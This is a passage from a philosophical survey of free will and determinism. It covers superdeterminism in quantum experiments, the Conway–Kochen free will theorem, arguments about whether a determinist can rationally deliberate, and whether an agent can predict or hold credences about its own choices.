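On the conditional account, she could have measured *a* with B as long as she would have done so if she had wanted to. This can be true in an ordinary deterministic world, because a slightly different brain state would have led her to choose B, and the photons would have been the same. It is false in the superdeterministic world, because however much she wanted to use B on ensemble *a*, she would have ended up measuring *b*.

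The conditional account has well-known counterexamples, such as Luke's case, so Waegell and McQueen turn to the view that abilities are dispositions. On that view, we keep whatever underlies her ability the same, vary the circumstances, and see whether she ever uses B on *a*. She never does, because the laws don't allow it, whereas even the glass packed in foam would break in some circumstances that the laws allow. Waegell and McQueen seem right that she lacks this particular ability.

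On Frankfurt's hierarchical account, by contrast, she chose A freely if she chose it because she wanted to, and wanted to be the sort of careful experimenter who would. Waegell and McQueen think this holds whether or not goblins cause the correlations.

They claim only that mentioning compatibilism isn't enough to settle the question. They don't conclude that superdeterminism destroys free will, since the experimenter is still free to do many other things.

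### Which way the goblins work

Waegell and McQueen describe two other kinds of goblins besides those that tamper with the experimenter's brain to make her choice suit the photons. One kind arranges both the photons and her choice, and the other predicts her choice and prepares the photons accordingly. None of these goblins needs to act faster than light, so it seems that a theory could involve interference with people's choices without the conflict with relativity that Weinstein expected.

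Waegell and McQueen find a restriction in all three cases, but the cases differ in important ways. Suppose a waiter can foresee every order. Before the diner speaks, he hides a spoon under her napkin if she is going to order spaghetti and a sharp knife if she is going to order schnitzel. Today he has hidden a knife. She can't order spaghetti with *that* knife under the napkin, because if she had been going to order spaghetti, he would have hidden a spoon. But she can still order spaghetti, and she has lost nothing she wanted from lunch. Now suppose the waiter picks the cutlery first and then drugs her drink to make her order match it. That does threaten her freedom, and it closely resembles what the neuroscientists do to Plum.

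This suggests how to extend the test to reasons-responsiveness and to List's view, which Waegell and McQueen don't discuss. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process behind the experimenter's choice would have responded to different reasons. Suppose a colleague had phoned to say that the left polariser sticks at 0 degrees. If the photons are prepared to fit the experimenter's choice, she would have understood the problem and switched to B, and different photons would have arrived. Her thinking responds to reasons as well as it would in any other deterministic world, and the account doesn't require us to keep the photons the same. If goblins tamper with her brain, she may ignore the call. Even if they instead give her reasons that lead to the setting they need, Fischer could object that the process is no longer her own.

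On List's view, we describe the experimenter in psychological terms, which don't mention the hidden properties of photons. Her psychological state just before she chooses may fit one physical history in which she uses A on *a* and another in which she uses B on *b*. If so, both set-ups are open to her. She doesn't have the option of using B on *a*, but she may not need it to be free in List's sense.

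One exception is a kind of superdeterministic model that, according to Hossenfelder and Palmer, contains no alternative states at all. If such a model described the whole universe, no psychological state could lead to two different choices, so List's alternatives would disappear, although they could survive ordinary determinism. They would disappear because of what Penrose called strong determinism, not because statistical independence fails.

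### Is the missing ability worth having?

Nobody ordinarily tries to use a setting on photons with particular hidden properties. The experimenter can't tell ensemble *a* from ensemble *b*, and if she decides to use set-up B on whatever photons arrive next, she will succeed. It is hard to think of a case in which being unable to use B on *a* would force her to break a promise or make her less blameworthy.

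The example also gives one person control of both polarisers. When Alice and Bob choose separately, as in the model with four lists, the law rules out only certain combinations of their choices, much as two diners can't both eat the last schnitzel. We wouldn't normally say that either diner lacks free will.

The experimenter still has a reason to care about the missing ability, because without it she may draw false conclusions from her samples. That is a loss of knowledge, but she can be wrong about photons and still control what she does.

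The result depends on the restriction being small and hidden. If a similar law connected doctors' choices with their patients' hidden health, so that a doctor could never give a certain drug to the patients it would have saved, then "I could have saved her" would be false in a sense that mattered very much to the doctor and to anyone who blamed him. If an experimenter could read the photons' hidden properties before choosing, she might try to pick a forbidden setting, and something would have to stop her. Existing superdeterministic theories avoid these consequences by applying only to quantum experiments and keeping the relevant properties hidden.

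### Coins and random number generators

Valerie Allori has a simpler argument that free will is irrelevant. Experimenters often leave the settings to a random number generator, and we can define statistical independence without mentioning human beings. Waegell and McQueen answer that we can also define determinism without mentioning human beings, and yet determinism still matters to free will. They are right that Allori's conclusion doesn't follow. But her example shows that we can decide whether a theory violates statistical independence without first deciding whether anyone has free will.

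Waegell has since tried to define exactly what it takes for settings to be free or independent. If statistical independence holds, it follows from Bayes' theorem that, for any setting *M* and hidden properties λ,

Pr(*M* | λ) = Pr(*M*).

This means the hidden properties don't affect how likely the experimenter is to choose each setting. In a superdeterministic theory, Pr(*M*) could be a half while Pr(*M* | λ) is zero. She would think she could have chosen *M*, but given the photons in front of her, she couldn't have. Waegell regards this as a direct limit on her free will. A deterministic theory can meet his standard, but he thinks supporters of Bohmian mechanics still have to show that theirs does.

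This seems to be a good account of independence but a less convincing account of free will. As Waegell says, the same standard applies to coins, and a coin that meets it has no control over how it lands. We also have to decide what to hold fixed when we ask what she could have done. Under ordinary determinism, the probability that she chooses *M* is already zero or one given the complete state of the world an hour earlier. Compatibilists think this doesn't matter, because we shouldn't hold everything fixed. They would need a special reason to hold the photons fixed. One possible reason is that the photons are part of her external circumstances, which Knowles thinks we should normally hold fixed. But Knowles makes an exception for facts that entail what the person wants, and in a superdeterministic theory the photons' hidden properties may be such facts.

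### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen drew a much more dramatic conclusion from a similar experiment. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, argue that if experimenters have free will, elementary particles have some too. Their theorem concerns particles of "spin 1". Measuring the square of such a particle's spin in any direction gives either 0 or 1. They make three assumptions:

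- **SPIN.** Measurements in three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0, in some order.
- **TWIN.** Suitably entangled particles give the same answer when Alice and Bob measure them in the same direction.
- **MIN.** If the laboratories are far enough apart, Bob can freely choose any of 33 particular directions, and Alice's result doesn't depend on which. She can freely choose any of 40 sets of three perpendicular directions, and his result doesn't depend on that.

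"Freely" means that the choice is not a function of anything that happened earlier.

Suppose that earlier events fixed how the particles respond. MIN implies that Bob's result can't depend on Alice's choice, so earlier events must have fixed a result for his particle in each of the 33 directions. TWIN implies that Alice's particle must give the same results, and SPIN requires exactly one 0 in any three perpendicular directions. But no assignment of results to these 33 directions can satisfy that rule, so earlier events can't have fixed the responses. Conway and Kochen say the particles respond freely in exactly the sense in which the experimenters choose freely.

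In their original paper, *The Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen say that they need to assume only "a minuscule amount of human free will", enough for experimenters to choose one of a small number of measurements. But if the past doesn't fix even one of these choices, the world is already indeterministic, so *Free will in the Free Will Theorem* (2025) objects that using the theorem to prove indeterminism is circular. Landsman (2016) writes in *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem* that the theorem seems to depend on an undefined notion of free will, which makes it vulnerable if we take it as a proof that libertarian free will exists. A compatibilist can also reject the definition of "free", since she doesn't think a free choice has to be independent of the past. Conway and Kochen dismiss compatibilism as "now unnecessary", but their proof contains no argument against it.

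In *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009) point out that physicists already knew that deterministic theories of this kind conflict with quantum mechanics. They also reject Conway and Kochen's claim that randomness can't explain the particles' behaviour. Conway and Kochen argued that all the random numbers could be generated in advance, which would turn a random theory into a deterministic one. But there are 40 × 33 = 1,320 combinations of choices, each with its own probabilities. Using the right list of random numbers would require information about both experimenters' choices at each particle, which violates MIN. Goldstein and colleagues show that the ordinary quantum probabilities satisfy all three assumptions if MIN means that one experimenter's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the other's results. Kochen suggested that MIN should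 apply to the result itself, but Goldstein and colleagues couldn't see what that would mean for a random result.

So the particles' "freedom" may be just chance. Conway and Kochen deny this because the two particles act together, which is why they call each one "semi-free". But two coins that always landed the same way would have no more control over how they land than one coin has.

Cator and Landsman (2014), in *Constraints on determinism*, remove the circularity by letting the state of the world determine the experimenters' settings as well as the results. They replace free choice with the assumption that every combination of settings and hidden variables is possible, so the theorem no longer involves anyone's will. It shows that determinism, this assumption, a locality condition and the quantum predictions cannot all be true. Superdeterminists can accept the proof and deny that every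 combination is possible, which is why the experimenter could not use set-up B on ensemble *a*.

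## Whether one can deliberate while believing the choice is already determined

An experimenter who believes that the past and the laws of nature have already fixed her choice of setting still has to choose one, just as a determinist reading a menu still has to choose a meal. Some philosophers think that someone with this belief can't deliberate without contradicting herself. The dispute is mostly about whether people have to believe, while they deliberate, that they are able to do otherwise.

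### The lazy argument

In *De Fato*, Cicero describes the lazy argument, so called because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all her life. If you are ill and fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus answered that fate often includes the means as well as the end. It makes no sense to say that Laius is fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal". If you will recover because a doctor treats you, your calling the doctor is as fated as your recovery. Determinism may entail that you will recover, but it doesn't follow that you would have recovered without the doctor.

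Alexander of Aphrodisias aimed a version of the lazy argument at deliberation. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (Hildebrandt, 2022) quotes his complaint that if earlier causes settle our actions, then even after deliberating we must do what we would have done anyway. Chrysippus's answer works here too, because deliberating is one of the causes of what we do. A diner with a nut allergy, for example, might have ordered a dish containing nuts if she hadn't stopped to think.

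Hildebrandt thinks another of Alexander's arguments escapes this answer. Nobody knows whether determinism is true. If it is false and we believe it, some of us may become lazy and fail to do good things we could have done. If it is true and we don't believe it, we lose nothing, since we will do what was necessary all along. Alexander concludes that it is safer not to believe it. This argument depends partly on whether believing in determinism makes people lazy, which is a question for psychologists. The claim that we lose nothing by wrongly rejecting determinism seems false, because false beliefs can still cause us to do harm in a deterministic world. For example, a judge might pass a crueller sentence because she believes that nothing determined the crime.

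### The soldier and the two doors

Richard Taylor, Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen, all modern critics of determinism, make a different complaint. They hold that someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows that she believes she can do either. But if determinism leaves only one of them possible, a determinist who understands this believes she can do only one. Van Inwagen concludes that rejecting free will condemns a person to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency" (quoted in Kapitan 1986, *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*).

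This problem doesn't arise for every determinist. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a compatibilist may believe both that determinism is true and that she can do otherwise, and that this isn't irrational even if she is wrong. The problem arises only for people who think they never have real alternatives, whether because of determinism or for some other reason.

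Two examples support the claim that deliberation requires believing in alternatives. Taylor imagines a soldier who knows that his officers strictly enforce their daily orders about carrying arms. Today's order is already on the board, but he hasn't read it. He can wonder what it says, but he can't deliberate about whether to arm himself. In van Inwagen's example, a man in a room with two doors believes that one is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which. He can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Dana Nelkin adds that he can still deliberate about which handle to try.

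A determinist seems to be in this man's position whenever she makes a choice, because she thinks only one of her options is open and doesn't know which. If he can't deliberate, it is hard to see how she can.

### Openness and efficacy

Kapitan first argues that a determinist, who believes that something has already determined whatever she does, need not believe of any particular option that something has determined her to take it or not to take it. She can lack the belief that an option is closed without believing that nothing in the world has closed it. When a hiker at a fork says that he can go either way "as far as I can tell", Kapitan takes this to mean that none of the hiker's beliefs rules out either path, and a determinist can consistently say the same.

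In another of Kapitan's examples, Nadia is choosing between 32 flavours of ice cream. She believes an astrologer who has told her there is one flavour she is already determined not to choose, but she doesn't know which. On van Inwagen's view, she can't rationally deliberate about which to order. Kapitan thinks this is unreasonable, because she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and knows she will get whichever flavour she chooses.

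Not knowing what one will do isn't enough, however, since the man in the room doesn't know which door he will leave by. Kapitan, Nelkin and Derk Pereboom therefore add that a deliberator must expect her deliberation to make a difference. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts Pereboom's version, which has two conditions:

- **Epistemic openness.** She isn't certain, of any of the options, that she will take it or that she won't, and she doesn't believe that taking it would conflict with anything she regards as settled.
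- **Deliberative efficacy.** For each option, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it for that reason.

The man in the room meets the openness condition but not the efficacy condition. Either door may, for all he knows, be the one he will leave by. But he also knows that one of them is locked and that he wouldn't leave by that door even if he judged it best.

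A determinist choosing lunch meets both conditions. She doesn't know what she will order, and she believes that she would order schnitzel if she judged it best and spaghetti if she judged that best. Both "if" statements can be true even though the past and the laws of nature allow her to reach only one of those judgements. The table includes a case from Kapitan in which only the openness condition fails.

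| Case | Open, as far as the person knows? | Would the action follow the person's judgement? | Can the person deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man wonders which door to leave by | Yes | Not if he judged the locked door best | No |
| The soldier wonders whether to arm himself | Yes | No, he will do whatever the order says | No |
| Nadia is sure that her dislike of chocolate and fear of a rash will stop her choosing it | No | Yes | No, not about chocolate |
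| A determinist wonders what to order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The efficacy condition may be slightly too strong. Chevarie-Cossette describes James, who is deciding which of two streets to take to work. He has no belief about whether either is blocked, but assumes for practical purposes that neither is. His deliberation seems rational, so it may be enough that a deliberator doesn't believe her choice would fail. The determinist still meets this weaker condition, but the man in the room doesn't.

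### "I shall swim, though I cannot"

Chevarie-Cossette nevertheless thinks that people who believe they lack alternatives can't deliberate quite rationally. Deliberation aims at a decision, and something is wrong with deciding "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". When Skye, who doesn't believe in alternatives, chooses between a run and a swim, she believes that she can't do one of them but doesn't know which. Deciding to swim while believing this is nearly as bad.

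Once Skye decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. But for a moment before that inference, she has decided to do something that, as far as she knows, may be impossible for her. This uncertainty can last longer. Suppose she promises to visit her mother in two weeks, and for the first week she suspects that she won't keep her promise. She then also has to suspect that she can't keep it, whereas someone who believes in alternatives could suspect that she won't go and still believe that she can.

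The obvious reply is that "I cannot swim" normally means that something would stop me if I tried, such as a broken arm or a closed pool. It would be silly to decide to swim while believing that. Skye believes only that the past and the laws of nature may already rule out her swimming, and she can add that they would do so by leading her to decide against it. Her plan could then be "I shall swim, unless it turns out that I was always going to change my mind", which sounds odd but is reasonable.

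Chevarie-Cossette considers it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom and responsibility, since we exercise our freedom most clearly when we deliberate. But Kratzer's point that "can" always means "can, in view of" something independently supports this distinction. And if "can" had only the conditional sense, Skye would be wrong to think that she lacks alternatives. She would have a reason to give up that belief, but no reason to stop deliberating.

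### Betty and the two buttons

In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen tries to show that a person can meet both of Pereboom's conditions and still be unable to deliberate rationally. In Cohen's example, Betty can press one of two buttons. The left one gives her $1,000, which would help pay off her debts, and the right one gives the money to Oxfam. She knows that she is often selfish, but not always.

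Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin and will use the result to control which button she presses. Either they will make her briefly more selfish and she will press left, or they will make her briefly less selfish and she will press right, but she doesn't know which. They won't change her judgement about what she has most reason to do.

Betty meets the openness condition because she doesn't know which button she will press. Cohen argues that she also meets the efficacy condition, which concerns only what she would do under *normal* conditions. Pereboom limits the condition this way because people can deliberate even when they know they may not do what they think best. Cohen's example is Brian, who is supervising a children's birthday party when a friend asks for help moving furniture that evening. Brian thinks he should help, and he can deliberate about whether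 to do so even though he knows the party may leave him in too selfish a mood.

But Cohen says Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. Nelkin, who thinks determinists *can* deliberate, has the same intuition about a similar case. Cohen then changes the story in stages, as Pereboom does in his four cases about Plum. Betty first believes that neuroscientists programmed her at birth, then that her community's training determined her choice, and finally only that determinism is true. Cohen finds no relevant difference between these cases and concludes that an ordinary determinist can't rationally deliberate either.

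Cohen also defends his verdict about Betty with a general principle. He argues that you can't rationally deliberate about whether to permit an event if you believe that someone else's action will be enough to cause or prevent it, and that you can't influence that action. His example is Alex, who is watching billiards on television. One ball will go in if the player strikes the cue ball to the left, and another will if she strikes it to the right. Alex can't influence the shot, so he can't deliberate about which ball to let in. In Betty's case, the neuroscientists have the role of the billiards player.

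Caruso replies that nothing Alex does helps to cause the result, whereas Betty presses a button because she decides to. He thinks rational deliberation requires only that the causes of the action pass through the agent and that the action result from her decision, so on his view Betty can deliberate in all four cases. Cohen foresaw this reply and admits that an exception for the agent's own decisions would rescue Betty's deliberation. He finds such an exception ad hoc, but Caruso disagrees.

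### Does it matter who caused the choice?

Caruso is right about Alex, but his requirement seems too weak. In Cohen's story, Betty's decision causes her to press a button, but her *judgement* about what she should do makes no difference to which one. She will press left and keep the money if the neuroscientists make her more selfish, or press right and give it to Oxfam if they make her less selfish, whichever she has concluded she should do. This puts her in much the same position as the man with the two doors, and it explains why Nelkin and Cohen agree that she can't deliberate.

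Brian, by contrast, may not act on his judgement, but it makes him more likely to help his friend. Pereboom could therefore replace the phrase about normal conditions with a requirement that the deliberator believe that, in her actual situation, judging an option best would make her more likely to take it. Brian and the ordinary determinist meet this requirement, but Betty doesn't, because she thinks her chance of pressing left is a half whatever she concludes.

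This also breaks Cohen's chain of four cases. He stipulates that the cases don't differ in what would have happened if things had been slightly different. If so, Betty would also have to believe in the last case that her conclusions make no difference to what she does, and determinism gives her no reason to believe that. If her conclusions do make a difference in the last case, that case differs from the first in the way that matters.

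The fact that someone manipulated the choice can't by itself explain why Betty would be unable to deliberate. As Cohen also says, it would be strange if she could deliberate as long as she believed that the neuroscientists were zombies without conscious intentions. Suppose instead that the neuroscientists work through her judgement. They make her care slightly more about her debts or slightly more about the poor, she thinks it over, and she presses whichever button she then judges best. If she knew about this beforehand, she might resent it and distrust her own conclusion. But she would still need to deliberate to reach a conclusion, and what she did would depend on it.

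Some people will find deliberation pointless even in this version, and they have a better case against the determinist than Cohen's original story provides. They could agree with Widerker's *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019), which argues that Pereboom can't explain how the determinist's situation differs from one in which deliberating would be irrational. The efficacy condition explains the difference in the cases of the soldier, the two doors and Betty (once that case is repaired), but it doesn't distinguish determinism from a case in which someone else has arranged the judgement itself. However, it isn't obvious that deliberating in such a case would be irrational.

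Cohen believes that his argument and Pereboom's argument about Plum either both succeed or both fail, because both depend on whether a person is the source of what she does. Caruso accepts Pereboom's argument but rejects Cohen's, because he thinks deliberation requires less control than basic desert does. The details of the two stories support Caruso. The neuroscientists change how Plum reasons, and his reasoning leads him to kill White, so his thinking affects what he does. One can agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame and still think that he deliberated.

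### Is deliberation under determinism something that merely happens to us?

Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, ask whether anyone in a deterministic world deliberates at all, whatever they believe about determinism. They define deliberation as an extended process in which an agent actively weighs incompatible options and chooses one through her own efforts. They argue that in a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws of nature fix every thought she has, including the thought of starting to deliberate. They conclude that she neither starts nor controls the process but is only an "arena" in which it occurs, so she seems to herself to deliberate but doesn't. In a libertarian world, even a convinced determinist could deliberate, though she would be wrong about what kind of world she lived in.

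Pećnjak and Anić apply this to a case from Levy's *Determinist deliberations* (2006), which argues that people can accept determinism and deliberate without inconsistency or psychological strain. Sally is in a room with two doors, one of them locked. She knows that the unlocked door is the one a perfect predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks she can deliberate, because which door she goes through depends on her deliberation. Pećnjak and Anić answer that she might as well grab a handle without thinking, since whichever door she goes for will open.

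They are right that Sally has nothing to think about, but only because the story gives her no reason to prefer one door to the other. Suppose the left door leads to the street, the right door to a cellar, and she has a train to catch. Either door will open if she chooses it, but if she picks one at random, she may end up in the cellar.

The main argument goes back to antiquity. According to Cicero, Carneades argued that if earlier causes bring about everything, then nothing is in our power. Chrysippus answered such worries by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. In the same way, something we see may start us thinking, but how we respond depends on what we are like.

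The comparison with a cylinder is incomplete, because a cylinder doesn't deliberate. The weak step in Pećnjak and Anić's argument is the move from "the past fixed her thoughts" to "she doesn't control them". As Dennett argued, the past doesn't control anyone, because controlling something involves watching it and correcting it. People do this with their own thinking, as when a woman planning a journey notices that she has forgotten the time difference and corrects her plan. A tune stuck in her head, by contrast, carries on whether she likes it or not. This difference between active and passive thinking would remain even if we discovered that the world is deterministic. Kapitan adds that a determinist can regard her choices as essential links in the chain of causes that leads to her actions.

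Pećnjak and Anić also say that there is no real weighing where only one outcome is possible. But kitchen scales really weigh flour, even though the laws of physics allow only one reading.

They could answer that scales don't *undertake* anything, and that an agent needs "complete control" of at least a good portion of her mental processes. It is doubtful that anyone has such control in any world. Thoughts often just occur to people, and nobody can choose each thought before having it, because choosing it would require thinking of it. A libertarian may still insist that an agent must be able to start or stop the process without anything determining her to. That may be a reasonable condition for basic desert, but if it were a condition for deliberation, the woman planning her journey couldn't know whether she was deliberating until physicists had settled whether determinism is true.

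## What an agent can know about its own coming choice

A determinist can deliberate about lunch as long as she isn't certain what she will order. But if determinism is true, someone who knew enough about her could apparently predict her order and tell her. Whether she would then be certain, and whether she would be right to be, depends on how she reacts to the prediction.

### The diner who does the opposite

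Suppose the diner is contrary, and whenever a forecaster tells her that she will order schnitzel or spaghetti, she orders the other. No forecast that he announces to her can be right. Yet she may be completely deterministic, with her order fixed by what she hears. A simple machine made from a light sensor and a switch could behave the same way.

The forecaster may be able to announce a correct prediction if her reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose he predicts the size of her tip, and when he says *x* pounds she leaves 9 − *x*/2. If he says £10 she leaves £4, and if he says £0 she leaves £9, but if he says £6 she leaves £6. Mathematicians call a value that matches its own result in this way a fixed point. There is always at least one if the tip has to lie between two limits and never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If she instead left £10 on hearing any figure below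 £5 and nothing on hearing £5 or more, there would again be no correct announcement.

If a diner orders whatever a forecaster says she will, every forecast he announces comes true. He could therefore control her by choosing which forecast to announce, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. She can prevent this by changing how she responds to forecasts.

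A forecaster can know what the contrary diner will order, even though telling her would make the forecast false. He can write her order in a sealed envelope or whisper it to the waiter. He may also know exactly what she would do after each announcement. No announcement to her will come true, just as no number equals itself plus one, so his failure to find one is no evidence against determinism.

### MacKay's forecast

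In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued in "On the logical indeterminacy of a free choice" that something similar is true of people who aren't contrary. He assumed that the state of a person's brain varies with what she believes. Suppose a scientist shows the diner a complete description of her brain as it will be at the moment she chooses. If she believes it, her brain changes, and the description is out of date. The scientist could instead look for a description that will be correct if she believes it, but it will be incorrect if she doesn't, so she wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that before she chooses, there is no forecast that she would be both right to accept and wrong to reject, even if everyone else would be right to accept one.

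The argument works best for complete descriptions of a brain. A forecast of what someone will order for lunch leaves out almost everything about the brain, and may come true whether or not the person believes it. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he always spent a long time over the menu and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. If she had told him so, he might well have ordered it anyway, and he would then have been wrong to reject her forecast.

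"Indeterminacy" also seems the wrong word. If the diner's friends are planning a surprise party, "there is a party tonight that you don't believe in" may be true, although she can't correctly believe it, and nobody would conclude that it is indeterminate whether there is a party. MacKay's argument likewise shows that there can be truths about her choice that she can't correctly believe in advance, but the past could still have settled them.

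### Lloyd's theorem

Lloyd argues that a decider can't in general foresee her decision faster than by making it, even if she asks for no outside forecast. He assumes that deciders are physical systems and that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no questions. The computer may use randomness or quantum effects, so the result doesn't depend on determinism.

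If deciders can take as long as they like, no program can work out, for every decider and every question, whether she will reach a decision and what it will be. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell in every case whether another program will ever stop. But real decisions have deadlines. Suppose we count silence at the deadline as a "no". Then, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) explains in its account of Lloyd's argument, a program *can* predict every decision. Lloyd shows that it can't always do so in time:

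1. Suppose a program F could predict, within the time limit, any decider's answer to any question.
2. Build a decider G that receives the description of a decider, uses F to predict how that decider would answer when given its own description, and answers the opposite.
3. G takes hardly longer than F, so it also decides within the limit, and F must predict it correctly.
4. Now give G its own description. F predicts G's answer, and G gives the opposite one. So F was wrong, which contradicts step 1.

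G is like the contrary diner, except that it makes the forecast itself. The proof shows that any method that can predict every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. As Lloyd puts it, "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself".

The proof doesn't fully support that summary. A quick method can still work for one particular person, as his wife's did, and someone may agonise for an hour over a decision that a friend can foresee in a second. When the outcome depends on every step of a long train of thought, there may be no quicker way to predict it, but the theorem doesn't identify which decisions are like that. Lloyd also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might know her decision before she does.

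Lloyd leaves open whether being unpredictable to oneself is a kind of freedom or only makes people feel free. He says a compatibilist can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while an incompatibilist can take them to explain an illusion. He proposes a test of four questions to ask oneself: Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and other people's, at least partly? Can I predict my own decisions? Anyone who honestly answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe they have free will. He thinks a thermostat would fail because it can't model itself, but a smartphone's operating system could pass.

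The test is about the belief in free will, and the results seem to bear only on that belief. As McDermott pointed out, ignorance isn't enough for free will, and self-knowledge needn't take it away. Someone who is sure that he will refuse a bribe tomorrow has no less control over his answer than someone who has no idea what he will do. If Lloyd had noticed his habit at the restaurant, he could have predicted his order and still been just as free to order something else. He might even have felt as free, so unpredictability may only partly explain the feeling.

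### Can she bet on her own lunch?

Someone who isn't certain what she will do might still have a credence of, say, 70 per cent that she will choose a particular option. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that people should have no such credences about the options they are currently deliberating about. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. This is stronger than the condition of epistemic openness, which only rules out certainty. Levi does allow people to have credences about other people's choices and about their own future ones.

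Both philosophers start from a standard way of measuring credence. If you would pay at most £7 for a bet that pays £10 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7, the ratio of the price to the prize. You should also be willing to pay up to £70 for a prize of £100, as long as such sums don't worry you.

Suppose lunch is worth £12 to the diner if she has spaghetti and £8 if she has schnitzel. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with bets like the following two. The first costs £10 and pays £15 if she orders schnitzel. The £5 profit would make schnitzel worth £13, so she should take the bet and order schnitzel. The second costs £4 and pays £6 if she orders schnitzel. The £2 profit would make schnitzel worth only £10, so she should decline the bet and order spaghetti. But the price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if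 her credence that she will order schnitzel determined which bets she should take, she would treat them alike.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the option she prefers. Suppose it costs £9 and pays £10 if she orders spaghetti. She can choose her meal and the bet together, so she has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Orders spaghetti | 12 + 1 = £13 | £12 |
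| Orders schnitzel | 8 − 9 = −£1 | £8 |

She does best by taking the bet and ordering spaghetti. This would still be true if the bet cost £9.99, and she would lose nothing even at £10. So if the price she will pay measures her credence, she must be certain that she will order spaghetti. Levi thinks that an act isn't really an option for someone who is certain she won't do it, so schnitzel would no longer be an option. The rules of rational choice would then exclude nothing, because only the options they recommend would remain. To avoid this, he denies that credences about her options have any place in her deliberation. He grants that she could have them without contradicting herself, as long as they didn't guide her bets, but he considers such credences useless.

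Rabinowicz objects that she has only shown that she is willing to take the bet *together with* ordering spaghetti. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't be willing to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Levi answers that in his example she controls both the bet and the order, so she has no room for doubt.

Even if Levi is right about this, the bets may be a bad way to measure her credence. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. He would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, because he would lie awake worrying. Betting on one's own lunch likewise changes the credence that the bet is supposed to measure. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, similarly argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of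 how to measure belief. The agent may have a credence before she bets, just as a drop of water has a temperature before a warm thermometer heats it.

Rabinowicz suggests a bet that wouldn't interfere with the diner's choice. She agrees on a price without any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, so she gains no motive to order either dish. Suppose the bet pays £10 if she orders spaghetti, and her credence that she will is 0.6. At a price of £5, she would expect to lose £1 if she had to sell. At £7, she would expect to lose £1 if she had to buy. If she wants to avoid both losses, she will agree only to £6, which matches her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever have so little idea which side of a bet they will be on. But the example shows that a credence about one's own choice can have some connection with betting.

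Spohn argues more simply that these credences are no use in making the decision. The diner should order what she likes most, however likely she is to order it. Rabinowicz replies that the credences could save her time, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive dish that she is very unlikely to order. He also asks why she should give up a credence she formed this morning on good evidence because she has now opened the menu. Hájek adds that an agent who had no credences about her own choice would have to lack other credences too. If he is deciding whether to holiday in Italy or Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he couldn't have a credence about whether she will worry.

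These replies seem to defeat the claim that such credences are irrational, but they don't show that a deliberator should treat them like any other forecast. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses Berislav Marušić's example of someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner is keen to take part but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the first runner would be making a mistake if she viewed her own odds in the same way, because keeping up the training, unlike winning a lottery, is up to her. She can still use the figure to plan, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid trying alone during a stressful month. Such plans can improve the odds of keeping a resolution, but not of winning a lottery.

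### How much of the dispute is about words

Joyce thinks that credences about one's own decisions are an essential part of deliberation. As the spaghetti starts to look better, the diner becomes more confident that she will decide on it. Her belief about what she will decide helps to make itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking, and she can ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. But Joyce agrees that "I am likely to order spaghetti, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

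Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think this is very close to the view Joyce rejects. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting approach in the 1920s, would have called the diner's growing confidence an intention and said that she forms a belief about her order only once she has that intention. Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. Ramsey and Joyce agree about what happens when she chooses but disagree about what to call it.

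In a second paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer the complaint about gaps. Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is thinking it over in the garden. We could say that her credence stays at 75 per cent until she finishes, or that she has none for the moment. It doesn't much matter which, as long as we say what we mean by "credence".

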